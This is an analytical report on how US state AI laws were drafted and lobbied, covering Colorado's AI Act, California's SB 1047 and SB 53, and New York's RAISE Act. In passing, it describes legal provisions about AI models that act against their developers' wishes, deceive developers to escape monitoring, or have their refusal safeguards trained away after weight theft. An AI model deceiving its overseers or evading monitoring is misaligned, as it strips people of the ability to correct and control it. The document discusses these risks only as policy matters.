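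Colorado's act came mainly from Connecticut. Maroney had got to know Robert Rodriguez, now the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, by asking him how Colorado passed its 2021 privacy law. In autumn 2023 they began meeting with an informal bipartisan group of legislators to learn about AI and agree on common definitions. Maroney's SB 2 grew out of those meetings and a separate Connecticut task force. According to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*, he shared the template with Rodriguez and with colleagues in Virginia and Vermont, who introduced their own versions. EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) reports that Rodriguez worked closely with Maroney on the drafting. Unlike SB 2, Colorado's version let the attorney general write detailed rules.

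SB 2 passed Connecticut's Senate but died in its House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado's legislature passed Rodriguez's bill in only four weeks, from 10 April to 8 May 2024. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the lobbyists who registered an interest in it. The ACLU's Colorado branch was among those trying to amend the bill, and a firm working for Amazon was monitoring it.

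Workday had two chances to influence this text. It sent Maroney its draft, and one of its executives presented the company's ideas to the legislators' group on 1 March 2024. Colorado's act has features that Workday favoured, including impact assessments instead of independent audits and no private right to sue. But Maroney and Rodriguez had both already passed privacy laws on the industry-friendly model, so the decision to leave out a private right to sue need not have come from Workday. The act also left out the phrase that mattered most to the critics, and covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a *substantial* factor in one. Workday probably influenced the framework, but it did not get the limit it wanted on whom the law covers.

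Maroney's group had quickly grown to more than 200 members from over 45 states by October 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that coordinated it. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, members including Maroney, Rodriguez and Bauer-Kahan said they planned to publish draft model bills for 2025. They said a model written by some members would not commit the rest.

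The forum stopped coordinating the group in February 2025. That April, Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reported that the group was "on pause". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was investigating whether the forum had used federal grants to promote AI laws in line with President Biden's agenda. Maroney said the forum had provided only administrative support. In Virginia, Amazon's funding had raised the opposite worry, that the forum might be too close to industry.

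### Two years of delay

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act, he expressed "reservations" and called on the legislature to improve it significantly before it took effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. Polis, who had pressed hardest for a different law, then called a special session that August, partly to try again. Several competing proposals failed in that session too. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, the divided legislature then settled on a last-minute amendment that only postponed the act, to 30 June 2026.

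The next draft came from a working group on AI policy outside the legislature. Polis convened the group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and its members included Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. Its meetings were not fully public, and a report carried by ArcaMax called the group small and cloistered by design. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported that the group published a complete draft bill on 17 March 2026 with the unanimous support of its members from the technology industry and consumer groups.

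Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April to overturn the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April, which may simply have put that agreement into effect. The working group had published its draft of the replacement bill the month before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the bill's contents, though it gave legislators another reason to hurry.

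Rodriguez and other leading Democrats introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on the evening of Friday, 1 May, with less than two weeks left in the session. Colorado Newsline found it virtually identical to the working group's draft except for one provision. The draft gave companies up to 90 days to fix an alleged violation, which Rodriguez had compared to a get-out-of-jail-free card. The bill cut the period to 60 days and ends the right in 2030 unless the legislature renews it. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

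At the committee hearing, Fox warned legislators that any further changes could upset the compromise. Each amendment risked losing the support of groups that had spent months negotiating. Rodriguez, who had sponsored both bills, said he was unhappy with the new one. He said technology companies had spent enough on the issue to build a new wing of the capitol. He gave no figure, and he had an obvious reason to blame money because he had been forced to abandon his own law. He also cited the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Businesses had been making their own case, too. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* mentions that critics blamed the 2024 act for the decision of Palantir, a data analysis company, to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

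The Chamber's part is better documented than the spending. It proposed the group, its president helped negotiate the draft, and the draft removed duties that businesses disliked. This looks more like capture than anything in Workday's campaign, but consumer advocates negotiated the same draft and testified for it. They may have thought it better than the alternatives. The 2024 act had still not taken effect, Colorado's governor wanted to change it, and the federal government was challenging it in court.

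### What the two texts require

The replacement changed more than its definitions. These are the main differences:

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated technology used to "materially influence" such a decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such general duty |
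| Testing | Impact assessments and a risk-management programme | No impact assessments |
| Telling people | Detailed public disclosures, plus notice to the people affected | Notice to the people affected, with more information on request after an adverse decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Companies have 60 days to fix an alleged violation, until 2030 |

Asha, whom the retailer's software scored badly, would have had no protection under the New York bill. Both of Colorado's texts would probably cover her, since 45 points out of 100 is surely both a substantial factor and a material influence, and the 2026 law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), expressly includes job applicants. Under the 2024 act, the retailer would have had to assess the software for bias before rejecting her and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the 2026 law,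 it has to tell her that it uses the software and, after rejecting her, give her more information if she asks. She would then have to work out for herself whether she had a discrimination claim under another law.

Colorado's 2026 law dropped the impact assessments that Workday had defended against critics who thought them too weak, so it is not a late victory for Workday's model bill either. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the law also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of automated decisions. Software vendors therefore can't use such clauses to pass the cost of their own discrimination on to customers. Insurers, lenders and health providers gained special provisions that were missing or less developed in the 2024 act, much as similar industries had sought exemptions from privacy bills.

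Connecticut's legislature also turned to disclosure when it passed SB 5 in 2026. The bill requires employers to give notice if they use automated tools in recruiting or personnel decisions, according to Shipman & Goodwin's *AI Bill Passes General Assembly*.

Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Before then, the attorney general has to turn the law's general duties into detailed rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that he scheduled a hearing on his draft for 26 October 2026. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies, banks and other businesses have asked him to revisit the draft. They object that the rules may conflict with existing laws and would give businesses too little time to comply.

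## California's SB 1047: a bill drafted with safety nonprofits

Workday took a finished draft to legislators, whereas SB 1047 began with a legislator. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, published an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023 and then looked for outside groups to help him turn it into a bill. The bill would have made California the first state to require developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

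### From dinners to a draft

Senator Scott Wiener said on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that people from AI labs and start-ups invited him to a series of dinners and salons. Guests there worried that the public's only protection from a dangerous model was the companies' non-binding pledges. His outline, SB 294, was an "intent bill", which announces what a legislator is working on. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that labs would have to test their most advanced models rigorously and would face strong liability for foreseeable damage. Wiener says he texted the outline to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to hate it, and heard very little back.

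Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener then approached the fund and two other groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, which put "technical meat on the bones" of his outline. The fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, Calvin said that CAIS created the fund partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help that a charity could not easily give. He added that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions on the text.

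Both sides of the partnership therefore confirm that the nonprofits helped write the bill. The stronger claim, that the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name", comes from critics such as Brandon Gorrell, writing in Pirate Wires, a technology publication. There is even less evidence that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, personally drafted any of it. He posted a detailed defence of the bill shortly after its introduction and testified for it in July 2024, and Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, called him one of its chief backers. He clearly knew the text well, but that doesn't establish which clauses he drafted, if any. Settling the question would require an early draft, or emails between the fund and Wiener's office.

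Astral Codex Ten, a blog that relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits another sponsor, Economic Security, with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener told Semafor that he had discussed the bill with OpenAI before drafting began. He says he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, some of whom had called it reasonable.

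### Three names on the first page

In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before its hearing, explaining existing law, summarising the proposal and usually listing who supports and opposes it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors on its first page. An Assembly committee named the same three in June. Wiener's office had already named them in February in the press release announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which also quoted a representative of each group.

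Anyone following the bill could therefore learn from the start that a CAIS affiliate was sponsoring it, whereas Virginians had no such notice of Amazon's part in their privacy law. But the listing did not include the sponsors' donors, who later became the centre of a dispute.

### A text built around catastrophe

SB 1047 covered models according to their size, unlike Colorado's AI Act, which covers software according to the decisions it influences. The version that the Senate committee analysed, dated 20 March 2024, applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as one. Wiener's office estimated that such a model would cost over $100 million to train and that none yet existed. The drafters targeted future models because they feared what those models might be able to do.

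The central definition was "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person;
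- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it would emerge only after outside experts modified the model. Calvin says the list's main categories followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which would make the list less specific to the safety movement than critics suggested.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out such capabilities, with a margin for safety. A developer that could make this "positive safety determination" had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't had to protect the model from theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not start training the model or release it if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Cloud companies had to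 identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut them off in an emergency.

The shutdown duty makes most sense for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, a possibility few legislators had thought about before. Ball (2024), then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, objected in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* that the bill codified "the stuff of science fiction". His more practical complaint was that a developer can hardly guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool, yet the bill required that guarantee under penalty of perjury. Calvin answered that perjury means lying on purpose and that an honest mistake would not count.

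The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. If Alder, the invented company whose model took 3 × 10^26 operations, had spent $300 million on development, excluding labour, it could face a penalty of up to $30 million for its first violation and up to $90 million for its second. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the deletion of the model. If Alder had set up a subsidiary to escape liability, the court could disregard the arrangement.

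### Spring and June: open models and audits

Wiener recalls about three months of near silence after he introduced the bill, until a few large accounts on X attacked it. Trade associations were also objecting by then. In a joint letter of 8 May, the software industry group SIIA (2024) and its allies argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. The state Senate still passed the bill that month, 32 to 1.

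The hardest argument was over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computer and had little control over what that person did with it. Quach reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, was among those pressing Wiener about developers' responsibility for modified versions. By June, the bill limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled. Wiener says he made this change, and others on open models, mainly in response to the open-source community.

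The June text also transferred responsibility to anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to adapt a covered model. Dogwood used only 10^23 operations to adapt Alder's model, so Alder would still have had to guard against dangerous uses of Dogwood's version.

An added requirement that training cost more than $100 million narrowed the bill further. The old threshold was based only on computing operations or performance, so smaller and smaller companies would have crossed it as computing became cheaper. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cited the cost requirement in response to critics who feared the bill would hurt start-ups.

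The same committee asked for changes that made the bill stricter. It removed an exemption from most of the duties for developers that could rule out hazardous capabilities, so every covered model would need a risk assessment. It also required audits by outside firms from 2028, and let the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027, though not the $100 million floor. It added a five-member board to oversee the division, with seats for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community.

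### August: what Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024), which would have had to comply with the bill, sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee seven pages of requests. It promised to support the bill if the legislature accepted all of them. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew the best way to make advanced models safe, so the state should punish companies for catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions. As evidence, it said that its executives had spent months writing a safety policy, and that applying the policy to a first product launch still revealed many ambiguities.

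Wiener's amendments followed on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results, as described by Calvin in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and by Anthropic.

| Subject | Rule before August | Anthropic's request | Rule after August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | Available for failing to meet the bill's safety standards | Only for lacking or ignoring a safety plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent risk of catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
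| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | As requested |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new regulator | No division, but an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | As requested |
| Prices for models and computing | Uniform and public | No such rule | As requested |
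| Adapting someone else's model | New duties from 3 × 10^25 operations | New duties from $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | No duties below $10 million |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | No such rule | Identity checks |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, with duties for contractors | Protection only for employees' reports about the safety plan | Broad protection, with lighter duties for contractors |

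Anthropic was one of several influences on these changes. Calvin's overview credits industry, academics and open-source developers, and he told Rodriguez that California's budget deficit was another reason to drop the new division. The bill was in the committee that examines costs, so the division was an obvious cut. Still, Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments came after Anthropic's suggestions, and the similarities between the letter and the new text are hard to explain without Anthropic's influence.

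The change in enforcement mattered most. Suppose Alder publishes a safety plan that calls for little testing of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nothing bad has happened yet. Under the earlier text, the state could have sought a fine of up to $30 million. The August text allowed a fine only if the danger was imminent, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order Alder to comply. Under Anthropic's version, the state could have done neither as long as Alder followed its plan and told the truth about it. If a catastrophe did occur, the weak plan would count against Alder under both the August text and Anthropic's version.

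The bill kept some of its enforcement, although a critic complained in Tech Policy Press that pressure from business had effectively erased it. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) was still worried about the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred. It also disliked the binding rules that a state agency could now impose on auditors. Some August changes made the bill tougher. They required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and allowed civil penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

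Still, this is clear evidence that a company loosened rules it would have had to follow. It counts as capture only if the public lost by the change, which depends on whether the threat of liability after a disaster makes companies more careful than supervision beforehand does. That question is unresolved. Anthropic's case for liability was plausible for a young field, but fines after a mass-casualty attack would come too late to help the victims.

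Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not give the support it had offered in July, because it had not received everything it asked for. The concessions won over few other opponents. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI mobilised against the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems.

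### The dispute over who was behind it

Ball had written in April that the bill seemed designed to satisfy "a small group of people" who believe that the spread of AI threatens humanity's existence. Other critics argued that a few wealthy donors had paid for a bill that reflected their own unusual beliefs. They pointed out that CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and one of its main concerns is the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Much of the movement's money comes from one man, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

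Gorrell also accused Hendrycks of self-interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that launched publicly in July 2024 with tools for testing AI safety, and developers might have bought such tools to comply with the bill. Hendrycks replied that the company did not plan to offer the required audits and that he had no part in any such work. Astral Codex Ten says he later gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company over the accusation. The drafting history also weakens the charge. The March text included a process for accrediting outside auditors but required developers to conduct audits only "as appropriate". The Assembly committee's amendments added the firm requirement for outside audits in June, although the sponsors may have encouraged it.

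The sponsors said Wiener had come to them for the expertise they supplied, but that he understood the details and made the decisions himself. Wiener dismissed talk of a secret process as "conspiracy-brain", pointing to the outline he had sent to investors and the draft he had shown to future opponents. He and the sponsors also argued that the bill mostly wrote into law promises that AI companies had already made in public.

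They also argued that the movement's concerns were widely shared. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Wiener has claimed support close to 80%. Kevin Frazier, a co-host of *Scaling Laws*, doubted that polls mean much on a subject most people have never considered.

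Popularity is also separate from the question Ball raised, since a law can be popular even if a small group chose its definitions, as probably happened here. But Wiener was interested in AI safety before the Action Fund existed, so the group's role in the drafting doesn't show that it bought the law. The fund gave him technical knowledge he lacked, which is what Hall and Deardorff mean by a legislative subsidy. The donations explain why a nonprofit could afford to provide it. Workday could pay for the same kind of help out of its own budget, and had a more direct financial interest in the result.

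### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the Senate approved the final text 29 to 9, well short of its near-unanimous vote in May. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

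Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. His veto message was several pages long, the longest Wiener had ever seen. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also warned that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

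Astral Codex Ten found the first reason hard to believe, because nobody in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare small developers, and Wiener had added the $100 million floor in response. The blog, which was on the losing side, guessed that Newsom was really repaying donors, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. Newsom's objection has some merit, since computing power is only a rough measure of danger, but it was as much a reason to amend the threshold as to reject the bill. He instead appointed experts to advise him on what California should do next.

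## California's SB 53: from an expert report to a negotiated law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed the experts who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener said he had based on their report. Safety groups and companies both quoted the report to support the wording they wanted, and most of the changes made in the last weeks before the vote favored the companies.

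### The working group and its report

Newsom convened the group in September 2024 and asked it to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what advanced models can do. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic, which made it hard for opponents to dismiss the report as the work of Wiener's allies.

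The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released its final report on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill but urged the state to "trust, but verify", according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. It made these main recommendations:

- companies should disclose how they assess and reduce the risks of their models;
- developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to;
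- the law should protect whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangers that break no law;
- independent outsiders should evaluate models, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks;
- any threshold for deciding whom a law covers should be easy to update.

The group argued for disclosure partly by citing tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that these recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had just vetoed, but that the group said little about legal liability.

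### From recommendations to clauses

In early 2025, before the final report came out, Wiener took the two parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial, the CalCompute public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, and put them into a new bill. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was now at Encode. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis recorded no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

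Wiener announced the expanded version on 9 July. All three sponsors linked it to the working group in statements published by Encode AI (2025). In a letter reproduced in the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched four recommendations to parts of the bill. They traced a paragraph requiring developers to explain their decision to release a model to a sentence in the report about how companies justify such decisions. The letter shows that the sponsors knew the text closely, but it does not show who drafted each clause.

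The incident-reporting rule followed the report closely. The group had written that combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users would produce the most evidence. SB 1047 had already required developers to report incidents. The July text gave them 15 days and let members of the public send in reports too. It put the attorney general in charge of the system, but the final law gave the job to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Wiener said choosing an agency for any law causes huge fights, because interest groups have favourites and the agencies often don't want the work. Both kinds of report survived, although the legislature later narrowed what companies must report.

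The whistleblower clause has a less direct connection to the report. Wiener took the idea from SB 1047, and the clause was in the bill months before the final report, which supplied a justification for it. California's general law protects employees who report violations of the law, but the working group pointed out that a company can do something dangerous, and break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company's conduct is legal.

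### The July committee makes the bill stricter

The July text still left out independent checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, persuaded Wiener to add yearly outside audits starting in 2030, giving the small auditing industry time to grow. The committee's staff wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. The committee's amendments also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where the 100 figure came from. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later said, "We had to pick a number," according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

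Another amendment limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. The committee's staff noted that Anthropic had just used that figure in its own proposal for a transparency law. The working group of experts had advised against general tests of company size like this one, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

The table compares the three main versions. The July column includes the committee's amendments.

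| Subject | March 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those using at least $100 million of computing power to train a model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | No rule | Published in "specific detail" | Published with less detail |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No rule | Assessments published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
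| Stolen model weights | No rule | Always reported | Reported only after death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest state penalty | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Local rules | Not preempted | Not preempted | Preempted |

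### What changed in the last two weeks

In July the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills that would cost the state money can go to a floor vote. It came out on 29 August without the audits and with a revenue threshold of $500 million. A longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. In its September analysis, the Assembly privacy committee listed all these changes and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

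The July version had several levels of penalty, and the $10 million maximum applied only when a company knowingly endangered life, or risked a catastrophe, for at least the second time. The maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million. For an accidental and harmless violation, such as publishing a report late, it was $10,000, and a company could avoid a first penalty by fixing the problem within 30 days. The September text replaced these levels with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and removed the right to fix the problem first. Alder, the invented company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, would therefore risk much less for repeated dangerous violations but, in theory, more for a late report. The $1 million maximum is 0.005% of its revenue.

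The new revenue rule also had mixed effects. Birch, which trained a very large model but earns only $90 million a year, had no duties under the July version. Under the September text, it must publish basic information about its model, report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. But a company earning $300 million no longer has to publish a safety plan. San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

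The other changes are easier to interpret. The July text protected an outside specialist whom Alder hired to look for dangerous flaws in its model, but the final law does not. It protects Alder's own staff only if their job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. Alder now sends the state confidential summaries of its assessments of models it uses only internally, so the public may learn nothing about those models' risks. And because the law preempts local regulation of frontier models, a city such as San Francisco can't fill these gaps.

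### When a company has to report stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Someone who steals them can run the model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that the thief can also train away its safeguards, such as its refusal to help make a weapon.

Suppose Alder discovers on 1 March that a hacker has copied its weights, but nobody has been hurt. Under the July text, the theft was a "critical safety incident", and Alder had to report it by 16 March. Under the September amendments, a theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so Alder would not have to tell the state. If someone uses the copy to make a chemical weapon in November and people are injured, Alder has 15 days to report the incident once it discovers the connection. By then the authorities have lost eight months in which they could have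 looked for the thief or warned possible targets.

The law's 24-hour rule for emergencies probably wouldn't help. It applies when a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. One type of incident does count before anyone is harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

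The July definition needed some narrowing, since it covered any unauthorised access to weights, perhaps including an employee opening the wrong file. But the legislature could have excluded trivial cases without making reporting depend on an injury. New York's legislature had already passed a bill that required a report when an incident gave clear evidence of increased risk.

### Who asked for the changes

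The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations sent detailed objections in July, and the September text addressed many of them. It dropped the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which they had called too broad. It excluded harms from publicly available information, harms from lawful federal activity, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute. It also removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. The associations did not get a 60-day period to fix violations, or a clear statement that developers aren't responsible for models that others have modified. The overlap between their requests and the changes is good evidence that they influenced the text, though other companies may have made the same requests.

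The final law narrowed whistleblower protections for contractors more than the associations' letter had requested. The associations objected to calling contractors employees, but suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would have protected both. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave a different explanation, saying AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He added that the sponsors took this concern seriously, so at least one of them seems to have accepted some narrowing.

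On 11 August, OpenAI separately asked Newsom to have California treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, but only if they are at least as strict. This provision may have been a partial concession to OpenAI or a way to prepare for a federal law.

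When San Francisco Public Press asked about the amendments, nobody at the capitol had taken credit for removing the audits or narrowing the definition of an incident. The associations' July letter doesn't show who wanted the audits removed, because they wrote it before the committee added the audits. Mebust said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", which could mean anything from correcting a definition to proposing a clause. Lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 trying to influence the bill (San Francisco Public Press, 2026), but not what it asked for. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details.

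The newspaper then asked for the legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff. California's Legislative Open Records Act allows the legislature to withhold lawmakers' correspondence but doesn't require it to. A company's emails to a bill's author may therefore stay private even though its letters to committees are public. This matters especially for SB 53, because Transformer heard that companies were lobbying mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public.

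### Two views of the result

Critics say industry weakened the law behind closed doors. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that if this was the only AI safety law California ever signed, it was "nowhere near good enough". The official analysis supports much of this view, since it attributes the changes to opponents' concerns and acknowledges that the audits had followed the working group's advice. But some of the criticism goes too far. San Francisco Public Press describes employees as unprotected until harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. The September text requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, so an eligible employee can be protected even if they speak up before anything happens or turn out to be wrong.

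Wiener and the sponsors see SB 53 as a law that could pass and get the governor's signature. SB 1047 had tried to make companies liable for neglecting safety testing, which Wiener said "didn't fly". SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, which turns their voluntary promises into legal duties. Woodside called this "evidence-generating policy", meaning that the disclosures would help legislators decide what to regulate later. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED (2025) that SB 1047's precise tests would have become outdated quickly, and that SB 53 could go further. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so the law would require little change from it and would hold its competitors to similar standards.

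The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His earlier veto makes it plausible that Wiener had to make some concessions, but not that he had to make all of them. Newsom's own experts had recommended independent evaluation, and the audits dropped from the bill would not have begun until 2030. The change on stolen weights is the hardest to defend as a practical compromise, because incident reports are exempt from public disclosure and a company could have told the state about a theft without telling its competitors. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

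## New York and Illinois: copying and extending California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law for the largest AI developers, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature then replaced most of it with California's text. Illinois copied much of the same text in 2026 and added yearly outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had dropped.

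### Who wrote the RAISE Act

The bill began with Alex Bores, a Democratic state Assembly member from Manhattan who has a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir for almost five years. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* described his unpublished draft in January 2025. Bores had started from SB 1047 and the complaints about it, some of which he thought fair. He kept the safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections, and left out the new regulator, the public computing cluster and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate's version in March.

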